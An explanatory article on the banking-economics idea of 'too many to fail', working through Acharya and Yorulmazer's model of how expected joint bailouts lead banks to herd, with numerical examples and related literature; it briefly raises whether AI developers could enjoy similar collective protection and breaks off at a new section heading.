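# Too many to fail: how shared risk can force a collective rescue, and whether it can also shield AI developers from sanction

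## What does it mean for banks to be too many to fail?

Banks are too many to fail when an authority rescues or spares several because they fail together, though it would close any one of them that failed alone. The idea comes from the economics of bank regulation. A regulator can usually sell a single failed bank to a healthy competitor. When much of the industry fails at once, few competitors remain to buy the failed banks, and a rescue with public money can become the cheaper option. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) also conclude in *Too many to fail* that banks expecting such a rescue have a reason to take the same risks as each other, so that if they fail, they fail together.

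Banks often fail together. According to a count cited in Rüffer's *Implicit Government Guarantees and Bank Herding Behavior* (1999), more than 130 of the International Monetary Fund's 182 member countries had serious banking problems in the 1980s and 1990s. Rüffer notes that most crises affected a large part of the banking system rather than just one or two banks.

### How a bank fails, and what a regulator can do with it

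A bank's depositors can ask for their money back at little or no notice, while the mortgages and business loans that the money funds run for years. For example, a bank might have loans worth 100, funded with 90 from depositors and 10 from its owners. The owners' 10 is the bank's equity, and it absorbs the first losses. If defaults reduce the value of the loans by 15, the bank holds 85 and owes 90. The bank has failed, because its equity is gone and it cannot repay all its depositors.

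A bank with good loans can also run into trouble if too many depositors want cash in the same week, because it can't turn ten-year loans into cash that fast. Such a bank is illiquid rather than insolvent. During a crisis, outsiders struggle to tell illiquid banks from insolvent ones, and Rüffer points out that this gets harder as more banks are in difficulty.

Deposit insurance is meant to prevent bank runs. A fund, usually backed by the state, promises to pay depositors what their bank cannot, up to a limit in most countries, so they have no reason to rush to withdraw their money. The promise also removes much of their reason to care what the bank does with the money, which is an old criticism of deposit insurance.

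There is often an unwritten promise as well as the written one. During the Finnish banking crisis of the early 1990s, for example, parliament required the state to guarantee that the country's banks could meet their commitments on time whatever happened. Economists call the expectation of such help an implicit guarantee. Depositors covered by a written scheme know in advance who gets paid and how much, but Rüffer stresses that payment under an implicit guarantee tends to depend on how bad the crisis is, which depends partly on how many banks are in it.

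Once a bank has failed, the regulator can do one of three things with it:

- **Sale to a healthy bank.** The buyer takes over the loans and the depositors. It knows how to judge borrowers and collect from them, so the loans keep most of their value.
- **Liquidation.** The regulator sells the assets to outsiders who run them less well than a bank would.
- **Bailout.** Public support keeps the bank open under its existing owners, who may lose part of their share. If the state takes equity in return for its money, the old owners end up with a smaller slice, which is known as dilution.

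Suppose that a healthy bank could get 85 out of the failed bank's loans and outsiders only 70. If outsiders buy the loans, the economy loses 15, whoever bears the loss. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite some evidence that this gap is real, a study by Christopher James of American bank failures between 1985 and 1988, which found that a sale to another bank preserved value that liquidation destroyed. Other industries with specialised assets have a similar problem. An airline that has to sell aircraft while every other airline is short of cash will not get a good price.

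A bailout avoids that loss, since the loans stay with people who know the borrowers. But the state has to raise the money immediately, with no sale proceeds to offset it. Acharya and Yorulmazer quote one estimate that the rescue of the American savings and loan industry in the late 1980s cost $180 billion, or 3.2% of GDP. Taxes raised to pay for a rescue also do economic damage, and a sudden government deficit can destabilize the currency.

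When a single bank fails, the regulator's choice is fairly easy. Selling it to a healthy bank avoids the waste of liquidation and brings in money that a bailout does not. But a sale needs a buyer with enough funds. Each further failure adds to the assets that must be absorbed and reduces the remaining firms' substitute capacity, which is their ability to take over the assets or customers of those that close. It also leaves fewer sound banks to lend to borrowers. When no buyer remains, the regulator must choose between liquidation and bailout, and it will choose the bailout if the waste from liquidation is greater than the cost of finding public money.

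### Failing alone and failing together

How often a regulator ends up without a buyer depends on how risky each bank is and on correlation, meaning how closely the banks' fortunes move together.

If two banks each have a one in five chance of failing and their risks are independent, as they might be if one lends to farmers and the other to shipping companies, both fail only one time in 25 (1/5 × 1/5). If both lend to the same farmers, each still fails one time in five, but a harvest that ruins one also ruins the other, so they fail together one time in five.

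| Outcome | Independent risks | Identical risks |
|---|---|---|
| Both banks survive | 16 in 25 | 20 in 25 |
| Exactly one bank fails | 8 in 25 | never |
| Both banks fail | 1 in 25 | 5 in 25 |

Neither bank has become riskier by itself. Over 25 typical rounds, there are ten bank failures in either case. With independent risks, eight of the ten happen one at a time, leaving a healthy bank that could buy the failed one. With identical risks, all ten happen in pairs, so there is never a buyer. An inspector who examined each bank separately would find no difference between the two cases. Real banks are somewhere in between, since only some of their loans overlap.

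If one bank fails, there is a one-in-five chance that the other has failed too if their risks are independent, and it is certain to have failed if their risks are identical. The failed bank's owners would therefore prefer identical risks if they expect the state to rescue two failed banks but not one. However, by sharing the other bank's risks, owners give up the 4-in-25 chance of being the lone survivor and buying the failed competitor, perhaps cheaply. Acharya and Yorulmazer's model centers on whether this trade is worth making.

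Joint failure, when all or most banks fail at the same time, can happen without anyone wanting it. Rüffer lists the usual explanations: bad luck, contagion from one bank to the next, and a shock that hits every bank. He thinks bad luck cannot account for so many crises, and he cautions that whether a shock hits every bank depends partly on the banks' own choices. Before the Asian crisis of 1997, banks in the region had borrowed heavily in foreign currency for short terms. When currencies fell and foreign capital left, all of them suffered at once, but only because all of them had chosen to borrow that way.

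Banks herd when they take on the same exposures as other banks so that they will survive or fail together. Banks with similar exposures are not necessarily herding, since two banks may both lend to farmers because most of the available business is in farming.

### A promise that nobody believes

The regulator can announce that it will never rescue any bank, however many fail, but it will have trouble getting banks to believe this.

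Parents driving two children to the seaside warn them that if they fight, everyone goes home. If the children believed the threat, they wouldn't fight. Three hours later they fight anyway, because they worked out before leaving the house that their parents wouldn't carry it out. The hotel is paid for, the sea is twenty minutes away, and turning round would spoil the holiday for the parents as well, so the parents drive on.

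Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The policy that is best to announce beforehand is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes, so nobody believes the announcement. They use *ex ante* to mean before anyone has acted (for banks, before they have chosen their risks) and *ex post* to mean after the outcome is known. The parents were honest and their wishes stayed the same, but the threat could affect how the children behaved only ex ante, and carrying it out ex post could only cost money.

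The bank regulator is in the same position as the parents, except that its promise not to rescue banks is expensive to keep only when they fail together. If one bank fails and a healthy one is ready to buy it, the regulator loses little by keeping its promise. When the banks fail together, it would have to sell all their assets to outsiders. Banks therefore have some control over whether the regulator will want to keep its promise, because they choose how much their risks overlap. Liquidation may still be cheaper than a rescue if outsiders can manage the loans nearly as well as bankers can, and in that case the threat remains credible.

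### How the idea developed

The worry that rescues encourage recklessness goes back at least to 1873, when Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, wrote that aid to a bad bank is "the surest mode of preventing the establishment of a good bank". His concern is now called moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the losses. Bagehot was writing about individual banks, and for a long time most of the theory also dealt with banks individually. For example, Mailath and Mester (1994), in *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure*, modeled the time inconsistency of closure policy with a single bank.

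Freixas (1999), in *Optimal bail out policy, conditionality and constructive ambiguity*, asked when a central bank should rescue an individual bank. His answer depended on how much uninsured debt the bank had issued. Because rescues are costly, the central bank in his model saves only some of the banks that qualify, and does so unpredictably. Freixas took this as a justification for central bankers' preference for staying vague about their intentions. However, he found that a rescue is always better when a bankruptcy would do too much social damage, which is the separate case of a bank that is too big to fail.

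Others had noticed that banks might be safer if they took the same risks as each other. An article in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, recalls John Maynard Keynes's 1931 remark that a sound banker is one who is ruined in the conventional way alongside his colleagues, so that nobody can blame him. Keynes was talking about reputation, but the article adds that supervisors cannot close all the banks or punish them all harshly. In 1984, Jack Guttentag and Richard Herring offered this protection as one of three possible explanations for banks' heavy lending to developing countries, which ended in the debt crisis of 1982–84. In this explanation, as Acharya and Yorulmazer describe it, banks kept their exposures similar so that any trouble would affect the whole system and governments would have to act. The other two explanations relied on banks misjudging the risk.

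Penati and Protopapadakis modelled the same lending formally in *The Effect of Implicit Deposit Insurance on Banks Portfolio Choices*, a working paper from the 1980s whose argument they published in 1988. In their model, each bank can lend in its own local market or in a common market that all the banks share. Losses in the common market hit all the banks together, and they assumed that the state would then protect even uninsured depositors. This makes deposits cheaper for banks that lend in the common market, so banks lend too much there. Penati and Protopapadakis thought this could help explain why banks had apparently charged too little for the risk on loans to poor countries.

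Rüffer made the rescue depend more directly on the number of failures. His basic model has two banks and two risky assets, and the government pays depositors in full if both banks fail but does nothing if only one does. If the banks pick the same asset, depositors are safe in every outcome and accept a lower return, and the banks' owners keep the difference. His banks "choose to live dangerously, and they also have an incentive to do so together". Rüffer also assumes the rescue, however. He gives good reasons why a government might behave this way, but the government in his model does not compare its options.

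The phrase "too many to fail" goes back at least to Mitchell's *Strategic Creditor Passivity, Regulation, and Bank Bailouts* (1997), as does the comparison of costs behind it. Mitchell studied banks that quietly extend loans already in default, either to hide their own condition or in the hope that things will improve. If the regulator discovers too many such banks, rescuing them costs less than closing them all, and banks may implicitly collude in handling defaults this way so that they will be rescued. In Mitchell's revised version of 1998, the regulator responds to this danger by becoming more lenient. It may, for instance, invest less in monitoring and punish fewer banks, so that more bad loans stay hidden.

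Acharya and Yorulmazer studied how the prospect of a bailout affects what banks choose to lend on, in a 2004 discussion paper whose final version appeared in the *Journal of Financial Intermediation* in 2007. In their model, a regulator who does what is best after each outcome lets healthy banks buy the failed ones when few fail, but may bail out some or all of the failed banks when many do. Banks anticipate this, and if a rescue would leave their owners with enough, they choose the same risks. Banks then fail together more often than they would if the regulator could bind itself in advance.

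The main novelty of their model was that it derived the joint rescue from the regulator's single aim, which is to maximize the banking sector's output after subtracting the costs of closures, bailouts and deposit insurance. The model does not assume that the regulator is weak, captured or badly informed, although any of these would make matters worse. The gain from herding is also different. In the models of Penati and Protopapadakis and of Rüffer, banks gain by paying less for deposits, whereas here the owners keep a stake in a bank that they would otherwise have lost. The 2007 version also compares large banks with small ones, which earlier work on rescue and herding had not done.

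None of this shows that banks actually behave this way. Banks have many other reasons to resemble each other, and Acharya and Yorulmazer presented their explanation as an addition to existing ones, including the kind Keynes gave. They also acknowledged in 2007 that no direct evidence linked herding by banks to regulators' leniency in joint failures. Evidence is therefore needed, as well as theory, to tell whether safety in numbers is a strong enough incentive to change what firms do. How far it extends beyond banking is also unclear, as is whether companies without depositors, such as AI developers, could count on the same protection if enough of them failed or broke the rules together.

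## How does an expected rescue lead banks to take the same risks?

Bank owners face a trade-off between the hope of a joint rescue and the chance to buy a failed rival. Acharya and Yorulmazer put a value on each, using a model with two banks of equal size and a regulator who does whatever is best once the banks' results are known.

### The set-up

Each bank borrows 1 from its depositors and lends it to companies in one of two industries. After one period the companies repay R with probability α0, and otherwise nothing. A bank whose borrowers repay can pay back its depositors and keep the rest. It then takes new deposits and lends for a second and final period, in which borrowers repay with probability α1.

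The two banks face identical risks if they lend to the same industry and independent risks if they lend to different ones. A bank's expected profit in the first period is the same either way, so the choice matters only because it affects what happens to the bank afterwards.

A bank whose borrowers default has nothing left to pay its depositors, so the state, which insured the first-period deposits, owes them 1. The failed bank's business can still make a second round of loans. If a bank runs it, the business is worth the expected repayment minus the 1 lent out, or α1R − 1. Outsiders are worse at collecting and get only R − Δ from loans that succeed, so they will pay at most p = α1(R − Δ) − 1 for the failed bank. The economy loses the difference, α1Δ, whenever a failed bank is sold to outsiders.

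The regulator judges each outcome by the banks' output minus the harm done by raising public money. Each unit raised causes harm of *a*. The unit itself doesn't count as a loss, since it only moves from taxpayers to depositors.

The round numbers in the table are hypothetical, and real banks fail much less often than one time in five.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α0 and α1 | Probability that borrowers repay in the first and second periods | 0.8 each |
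| R | Repayment that a bank collects on loans of 1 | 3 |
| Δ | Amount by which outsiders collect less | 0.75 |
| a | Harm done by each unit of public money | 0.25 |
| α1R − 1 | Value of a failed bank's business to another bank | 1.4 |
| p | Value of the same business to outsiders | 0.8 |

### What the regulator does after each outcome

There are four possible outcomes after the first period: both banks survive, only the first survives, only the second survives, or both fail.

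If both survive, the regulator has nothing to do. Each bank expects to earn 1.4 in the second period, and together they produce 2.8.

If only one bank survives, the regulator sells it the failed bank. The model gives the survivor all the bargaining power, so it offers 0.8, just enough to match the outsiders. It can afford this because it has 2 left from the first period after repaying its depositors. The failed bank's business is worth 1.4 to the survivor, which therefore gains 0.6, or α1Δ, while the failed bank's owners get nothing.

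The regulator is also content with this sale. It must pay the failed bank's depositors 1 and receives 0.8 from the buyer. The other 0.2 comes from public money, which does harm of 0.05. Selling to outsiders would raise the same 0.8 but waste 0.6 of output. A bailout would avoid the waste but bring in no money, so the harm would rise to 0.25. The sale to the surviving bank is better than both, and it leaves total output of 2.75 after the fiscal cost.

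If both banks fail, the only possible buyers are outsiders, and the regulator has three options:

- It can sell both banks to outsiders, who produce 0.8 with each. The sales raise 1.6 of the 2 owed to depositors, and finding the other 0.4 does harm of 0.1. The result is 1.5.
- It can bail out both. The banks produce 2.8, but all of the 2 comes from public money, which does harm of 0.5. The result is 2.3.
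- It can bail out one and sell the other, for a result of 1.9.

Bailing out both banks is best. More generally, selling a failed bank to outsiders wastes α1Δ, while bailing it out means replacing the sale proceeds, p, with public money, which does harm of ap. The regulator chooses the bailout if α1Δ is greater than ap. In the example, α1Δ is 0.6 and ap is 0.2. The regulator would prefer to sell only if each unit of public money did harm of more than 0.75, three times as much as in the example.

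Each unit of public money does the same harm as the last, so the comparison is the same for both banks and the regulator never wants to treat them differently. Acharya and Yorulmazer also considered the case where the harm per unit grows with the size of the rescue. The regulator may then save one bank and liquidate the other, but they report that their results are otherwise qualitatively the same.

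### What the banks choose

When the regulator bails out a bank, it can take a share β of the bank's equity, so the owners expect (1 − β)(α1R − 1). Suppose for now that the regulator can take at most a tenth. The owners then expect at least 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26.

| Outcome | Owners' expected second-period profit | Output after fiscal cost | Probability with different industries | Probability with the same industry |
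|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both survive | 1.4 each | 2.8 | 64% | 80% |
| Only one survives | 2.0 for the survivor, 0 for the other | 2.75 | 32% | 0% |
| Both fail | At least 1.26 each | 2.3 | 4% | 20% |

In the table, a bank in a different industry from its rival has a 16% chance of being the only survivor and a 16% chance of being the only failure. If it moves to its rival's industry, the two banks survive or fail together. The bank then loses the 0.6 it would have made by buying its rival when it would have been the only survivor, but its owners get 1.26 instead of nothing when it would have been the only failure.

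The two changes are equally likely, so the bank only has to compare 1.26 with 0.6. It chooses the same industry. Over all outcomes, its owners expect 1.372 from the second period if the banks herd and about 1.266 if they don't.

In general, banks choose the same industry if (1 − β)(α1R − 1) is greater than α1Δ. The left side is what the owners keep after a rescue, and the right side is the lone survivor's profit from its purchase. The probability of failure in the first period, 1 − α0, appears on neither side, so it affects how much the owners gain from herding but not whether they gain. In this model, owners who think failure very unlikely would still herd, but they would expect to gain less from it.

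The banks don't need to conspire. Each simply does better by lending where the other lends, and it makes no difference which industry they end up in. (The reasoning changes when one bank is much larger, because a small bank cannot buy a big one.)

Herding doesn't change expected first-period output, because each bank still succeeds four times in five. The loss comes in the second period, when a single failure reduces output by 0.05 in this example and two failures at once reduce it by 0.5. Expected second-period output would be 2.764 if the banks lent to different industries and were still bailed out on the rare occasions when both failed. With herding, it is 2.70.

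### Why the regulator can't simply impose harsh terms

The state could rescue the banks but make their owners pay for it. If it took a large enough share, a rescue would be worth less to the owners than the chance to buy a failed rival, and the banks would go back to lending to different industries. In the example, the state would need to take about 57%, leaving the owners with 0.6 out of 1.4.

But the owners still have to run the bank. Acharya and Yorulmazer assume that owners can choose a bad project over a good one, for instance by lending to companies run by their friends. Bad loans bring in D less than good ones when they succeed, but they give the owners a private benefit b that the owners don't have to share.

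Owners who hold the whole bank make good loans because they would bear the whole loss D, which is larger than b. Owners who hold only a share s would bear a loss of sD but still get all of b, so they make good loans only if sD is at least b. Their share must therefore be at least θ = b/D, and the state can take at most 1 − θ without giving them a reason to run the bank badly.

If D is 1 and b is 0.9, θ is 0.9 and the state can take at most 10%. Suppose it takes 57% anyway. The owners keep 43%, so they lose only 0.43 by making bad loans and gain 0.9. They therefore make bad loans, and the bank is worth 0.8 × (3 − 1) − 1 = 0.6, less than the 0.8 that outsiders would have produced with it. Rescuing both banks on these terms gives 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7, compared with 1.5 from selling both to outsiders and 2.3 from a rescue that takes no more than 10%. The model needs D to be greater than Δ so that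 a bank whose owners make bad loans does worse than one run by outsiders.

A threat of harsh terms therefore fails for the same reason as a threat of no rescue. Before the banks lend, the regulator wants them to believe it will take 57%. But once both banks have failed, taking 57% would ruin the banks it has just paid to save, so it will take 10% or less. The banks know this when they lend, so they take the same risks.

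In the model, the regulator can deter herding if owners need only a small enough stake to run a bank well. If they needed to keep only 40%, the state could take 57% without causing any harm, and the banks would diversify. The regulator wouldn't need to commit to this in advance. It can't turn its stake into cash quickly enough to help pay the depositors, so after a failure it is indifferent between all the shares that leave the owners well behaved, and it can pick the one that deters herding. In the example, harsh terms work as long as θ, the share owners must keep, is below about 0.43, so herding arises only when owners must keep a larger stake.

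Acharya and Yorulmazer expect this to be true mainly where governance is poor, which lets owners easily enrich themselves at the bank's expense. They cite a study by Caprio, Laeven and Levine of 244 banks in 44 countries. Fewer than a quarter of the banks were widely held, meaning nobody owned 10% or more of the votes. Banks were worth more when insiders owned more of them, especially where the law protected shareholders poorly. Acharya and Yorulmazer also cite Paola Sapienza's finding that state-owned banks in Italy lent inefficiently, which supports the idea that a rescue can leave the state owning too much of a bank.

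This evidence fits the assumption, but it doesn't measure θ. It also fits some countries much better than others. Over 90% of the banks that Caprio and his colleagues examined in the United States, Canada and Ireland were widely held. The managers who choose the loans in such a bank own little of it, so taking shares from its scattered owners may not change how the managers lend. Charles Goodhart made the related objection that managers respond to the threat of losing their jobs, whatever happens to the bank. If so, a regulator could save the bank and still deter its managers by firing them. Acharya and Yorulmazer answer that the managers' expertise may make them indispensable. That is plausible for a family bank whose owners know every borrower, but harder to believe of a large bank with hundreds of people who could take over.

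### When a promise to liquidate is worth making

If the regulator can't impose harsh terms, it can only threaten to sell both banks to outsiders whenever both fail. Owners who believed this threat would expect to receive nothing from a joint failure, so they would lend to different industries for the chance to gain 0.6 as the only survivor.

With a believed promise, both banks survive 64% of the time, one survives 32% of the time, and in the remaining 4% the regulator carries out the liquidation. Expected second-period output is

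0.64 × 2.8 + 0.32 × 2.75 + 0.04 × 1.5 = 2.732.

If the banks expect bailouts and herd, it is

0.8 × 2.8 + 0.2 × 2.3 = 2.70.

So the regulator would make the promise if it could bind itself. But after a joint failure, liquidation gives 1.5 and a bailout gives 2.3. Keeping the promise would then mean giving up 0.8 for an average gain of 0.032, so the banks don't believe the regulator will keep it.

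Promising to liquidate banks that fail together isn't always worthwhile. Banks with independent risks sometimes fail together by coincidence, and a regulator bound by the promise would have to liquidate both. If this happens often enough, it does more harm than the herding the promise prevents. The promise is worth making only if α0 exceeds 1 − ap/(α1Δ), which is 0.667 in the example. If α0 were 0.6, independent banks would both fail 16% of the time. A believed promise would then give 2.568, compared with 2.60 for herding with bailouts, so the regulator would accept the herding even if it could prevent it with such a promise.

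A gentler promise would be to save one of the two banks, picked at random. A 50% chance of 1.26 is worth 0.63 to the owners, still slightly more than 0.6, so the banks would keep herding. If θ were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the state could take 20% of the bank it saved. The owners' expected value would then fall to 0.56, below 0.6, and the banks would diversify.

This promise costs less to keep than a promise to liquidate both, so it is worth making for riskier banks too. The required α0 is 1 − 2ap/(α1Δ + ap), or 0.5 with these numbers. Acharya and Yorulmazer treat this threshold as the higher of the two, but by their formulas it is the lower whenever a bailout is better than liquidation. This error changes which promise the regulator would choose in part of the range, but it doesn't affect the main result, that the regulator will want to break the promise afterwards.

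More expensive public money makes bailouts rarer in the model, because liquidation becomes the better choice in more cases. Where the regulator still prefers a bailout, however, it increases the loss from herding. If each unit of public money does harm of 0.5 rather than 0.25, the regulator in the example still rescues both banks and the banks still herd, but a believed promise would be worth 0.112 instead of 0.032. Acharya and Yorulmazer therefore expect the greatest losses in countries with a large banking sector, a narrow tax base and poor access to borrowing. Such a country may lose more from herding than a rich one even if it rescues its banks less often.

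Acharya and Yorulmazer note that real regulators, unlike the one in these calculations, also worry about their reputations and about elections. Those with short horizons may practise forbearance, delaying or forgoing an intervention that their rules call for, even when closing the banks would be better. That would strengthen the incentive to herd. A regulator required to balance its budget would want large stakes in the banks it rescued. Because large stakes lead to bad lending, it would liquidate more banks than it should. Those liquidations would be wasteful, but the prospect of them could discourage herding.

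### How much depends on the assumptions

The survivor's bargaining power is one of the model's simplifications, and it makes herding less likely. A lone survivor that captures the whole 0.6 has the strongest possible reason to stay different. Acharya and Yorulmazer point out that if it had to share this gain, banks would be keener to herd, and the state would need to take a larger stake to stop them. If competition among buyers let the regulator charge a higher price, for example, and the survivor kept only 0.3, the state would have to take 79% of a rescued bank instead of 57%. (This holds when the rest goes to the state. If it went to the failed bank's owners, failing alone would also become more attractive, and the two effects would cancel out.)

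Some surviving banks profit greatly from another bank's failure. When the American lender Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, First Citizens Bank bought $72 billion of its assets at a discount of $16.5 billion (Fortune, 2023). First Citizens booked a gain of $9.82 billion on the purchase, according to Reuters' *First Citizens BancShares records $9.8 bln gain from Silicon Valley Bank purchase* (2023), and its quarterly profit rose to $9.50 billion from $264 million a year earlier. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American deposits and arranged the sale, received shares worth $500 million and agreed to split losses on some of the loans. The gain is an accounting figure, and part of the discount was presumably payment for taking on doubtful loans. Still, the case shows that a healthy bank can gain far more from buying a failed bank's assets at the right moment than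 it earns in ordinary profits.

The more specialised bank assets are (a larger Δ), the more likely a rescue is, which encourages herding. But a larger Δ also makes surviving alone more profitable, because the survivor can buy the failed bank's assets at the low price outsiders would pay. Acharya and Yorulmazer conclude that the overall effect on herding is ambiguous. In the example, banks would stop herding if Δ rose above 1.575, even though the regulator would then be more willing to save them.

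It is also hard to measure how badly outsiders do, because they don't buy banks at random. *Private Equity and Financial Stability*, a study of private-equity firms that bought failed American banks, found that these firms took banks that had less capital and lower profits before failing, and 27% more construction and development lending. These banks were also a worse fit for healthy banks nearby. If they did poorly under their new owners, it would be hard to tell whether the owners or the loans were the cause.

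The model's third assumption is that the regulator can't make any rule that depends on how closely the banks' risks match. The credibility of its threats matters only because of this limit. Without it, the regulator would simply order the banks to lend to different industries, rescue them on the rare occasions when both still failed, and get the full 2.764.

Acharya and Yorulmazer don't defend this assumption at length, but they mention that banks can share risks through interest-rate derivatives and mortgages as well as through lending to the same industry, which suggests why a rule might be hard to write. In *A Theory of Systemic Risk and Design of Prudential Bank Regulation*, Acharya (2009) concluded that the best regulation would depend on both a bank's own risk and the risk it shares with other banks. The 2007 result is therefore best read as describing what happens when supervisors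 look at banks one at a time, and whether they could do otherwise is a question about remedies.

The most doubtful assumption is that banks lose nothing by lending to the same industry. In the model, R stays at 3 whether or not the banks compete for the same borrowers. In practice, competing banks will probably have to offer borrowers better terms, and a bank that moves into an unfamiliar industry may choose its borrowers badly.

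A small loss of this kind is enough to end herding in the example. Herding is worth about 0.106 to each bank. Suppose it also reduces what a bank collects on successful first-period loans by m. The bank succeeds 80% of the time, so it loses 0.8m on average. It no longer gains from herding once m is greater than 0.132, which is less than 7% of the 2 that it earns when its loans succeed.

If banks were safer, an even smaller loss would make herding unprofitable. With a 2% chance of failure in the first period instead of 20%, this would happen once m passed 0.013. A bank benefits from a rescue only if it fails, but it earns thinner margins every time it succeeds. The incentive to herd for a rescue should therefore be strongest among banks that see a real danger of failing, and weak among banks that feel safe.

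Acharya and Yorulmazer accept the force of this objection. They had already noted in *A theory of procyclical bank herding* (2004) that two things discourage herding: banks earn better margins when they lend to different industries, and a failed bank's depositors move to the bank that survives. In the paper on rescues, they reply that banks can share risks, and so fail together, without competing for borrowers. Several banks can join in a single large loan, known as a syndicated loan, as many did when lending to developing countries before 1982 and to telecom companies in the late 1990s. Banks can also take the same position on interest rates, or lend to each other so that one bank's failure causes the next to fail.

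In another version of the model, each bank can divide its money between a common asset and one of its own instead of putting it all into one. Banks still put too much into the common asset.

Data on American lending suggest that copying another bank's loans would be costly. *Specialization in Banking* (Blickle, Parlatore and Saunders, 2023) examined the business loans of 40 large banks between 2012 and 2021, using reports that cover more than three-quarters of such lending in the country. The average bank put 8.2 percentage points more of its business lending into its favourite industry than it would have if it had lent in proportion to each industry's size. Its loans there were less likely to go bad, which Blickle and colleagues attribute to better knowledge of the borrowers. When capital was tight, banks protected lending to their favourite industry and cut back elsewhere.

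A bank that left its own speciality to follow another would give up some of this knowledge. It would lose money mainly through defaults rather than through the interest it charged, because banks offered cheaper loans in their favourite industries to attract good borrowers, and the more specialised banks earned slightly lower returns overall. The study does not rule out the authors' reply, because it covers business loans of over $1 million and does not show whether the same banks were making matching bets on mortgages or interest rates.

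### Herding needs other banks to follow

With only two banks, either one can make them succeed or fail together by moving to the other's industry. With many banks, no single bank can do this, so they may still diversify even if they expect a rescue. *Too Correlated to Fail* (Chari 2014) gives an example with many small banks that can lend to home buyers in New York or Florida. There is a 5% chance of a housing collapse in New York, a 5% chance of one in Florida, and a 90% chance of neither. Normally 10% of borrowers in a state default, but 30% do in a collapse. A mortgage of $1 returns $1.50 if the borrower pays. The government covers all failed mortgages if more than 25% fail across the country, and otherwise does nothing.

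If all the other banks split their lending equally between the states, no more than 20% of mortgages can fail, so no rescue will come and a cautious bank should split its lending too. Suppose instead that all the others lend only in New York. If New York collapses, the government rescues every bank, including one with half its money in Florida. If Florida collapses, there is no rescue, and the bank with half its money there gets back $1.20 per dollar while the New York lenders get $1.35. Lending in Florida protects the bank only against a New York collapse, which the government will already cover, so the bank does better to lend only in New York too.

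Either pattern can therefore sustain itself. Chari shows that expected bailouts make herding possible where it otherwise would not be, but something else has to determine whether the banks start to herd. The example's result differs from Acharya and Yorulmazer's because no single bank can trigger a rescue and no bank earns a reward for surviving while others fail. Chari also fixes the 25% threshold in advance instead of deriving it from the government's interests. A fuller treatment of many banks has to address all three points.

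Banks might also match each other's risks for reasons unconnected with rescue. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2008) studied a case in which one bank's failure makes lenders suspicious of the others, so a surviving bank has to pay more to borrow. Banks take similar risks to reduce that expected cost. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey, discusses both this motive and the hope of a bailout.

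Jackson and Pernoud (2025), in *Optimal Regulation and Investment Incentives in Financial Networks*, found that banks that owe each other debts have another reason to make the same investments. A bank receives the most from its partners when they are solvent, and it benefits from those payments only if it is solvent too. If it is going to fail, it would rather do so when its partners are also failing and have little to pay it anyway. Jackson and Pernoud derive this result without any bailout, so the incentive would remain even if a regulator could convince banks that no rescue would ever come.

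## How does being too many differ from being too big?

Owners of a bank that is too big to fail can expect a rescue whatever happens to other banks, because its failure alone would do too much damage. Owners of a small bank can expect a rescue only if other banks fail too. Acharya and Yorulmazer compared the two positions by making one bank in their two-bank model much larger than the other.

### A large bank and a small one

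Suppose the large bank has three times the deposits and loans of the small one, and every other number in the example stays the same. If only the small bank fails, the large bank buys it as before. It has 6 left after repaying its depositors, pays 0.8 and gains 0.6.

If only the large bank fails, the small bank can't afford to buy it, because outsiders would pay 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 for the large bank's business and the small bank has only 2. (A survivor can't afford a failed bank more than 2.5 times its size, since 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5.) The regulator therefore faces the same choice as when two equal banks fail together. Selling to outsiders would waste 1.8 of output. A bailout would replace 2.4 of sale proceeds with public money, which does harm of 0.6, so the regulator chooses the bailout.

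In this model, both problems come from a lack of substitute capacity. Either one large failure or several small ones can leave the regulator without a buyer. But the two banks' owners have very different reasons to care about what the other bank does.

| Outcome | Small bank's owners expect | Large bank's owners expect | Probability with different industries | Probability with the same industry |
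|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both survive | 1.4 | 4.2 | 64% | 80% |
| Only the large bank survives | 0 | 4.8 | 16% | 0% |
| Only the small bank survives | 1.4 | 3.78 | 16% | 0% |
| Both fail | 1.26 | 3.78 | 4% | 20% |

The small bank loses nothing by lending to the same industry as the large one, because it can't buy the large bank and so surviving alone is worth no more to it than surviving together. It also gains 1.26 in the 16% of cases where it would otherwise have failed alone, so copying the large bank is worth about 0.20 to its owners.

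If the large bank fails, its owners get 3.78 whether or not the small bank also fails. If they share the small bank's risks, they lose only the chance to buy it cheaply, which is worth 0.6 in 16% of cases, or about 0.10 on average.

The small bank wants to copy the large bank's lending, while the large bank wants to lend differently. If both lend to farmers, the large bank does better by switching to shipping companies. The small bank then does better by following it, which gives the large bank a reason to switch back. Whatever fixed choices the two banks make, one of them will want to change. This is like the children's game matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ.

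Neither bank has a reason to change its strategy only when both choose between farming and shipping at random, with equal odds. If the small bank lent to farmers 60% of the time, the large bank would always choose shipping, and the small bank would then want to always choose shipping too. With equal odds, they end up in the same industry half the time, so the chance of joint failure is halfway between 4% and 20%, or 12%.

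The 12% assumes that both banks choose their loans at random and at the same time, though real bankers don't lend at random. If the small bank can see where the large one has lent before it lends, it will copy, and the chance of joint failure rises to 20%. If the large bank can respond to the small one instead, the chance falls to 4%. The first case seems more realistic, since a large bank's lending is easy to notice and slow to change. American regional banks, for example, followed larger ones into lending to developing countries before 1982.

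Acharya and Yorulmazer conclude that being too many to fail matters more to small banks than to large ones. By their formulas, however, this requires a wide gap in size. If the large bank were 2.4 times the size of the small one instead of 3, the small bank could just afford to buy it. The small bank would then gain more by surviving alone (1.44) than from a rescue (1.26), so it would want to differ from the large bank. The large bank's owners would lose everything if their bank failed alone, so they would want to copy the small bank.

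The same reversal would happen if the regulator could sell a large failed bank in pieces, because the small bank could then buy as much as it could afford. Regulators can sometimes do this. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets shortly before it failed in 2023, according to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal. First Citizens bought only $72 billion of them.

In the example, rescuing the large bank also does much more harm than any copying by the small one. A bailout of the large bank costs society 0.75, so with a one-in-five chance of failure the average cost is 0.15, wherever the banks lend. Copying by the small bank adds at most 0.032, though the harm might not be minor by comparison if hundreds of small banks did the same.

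### Large, similar or connected

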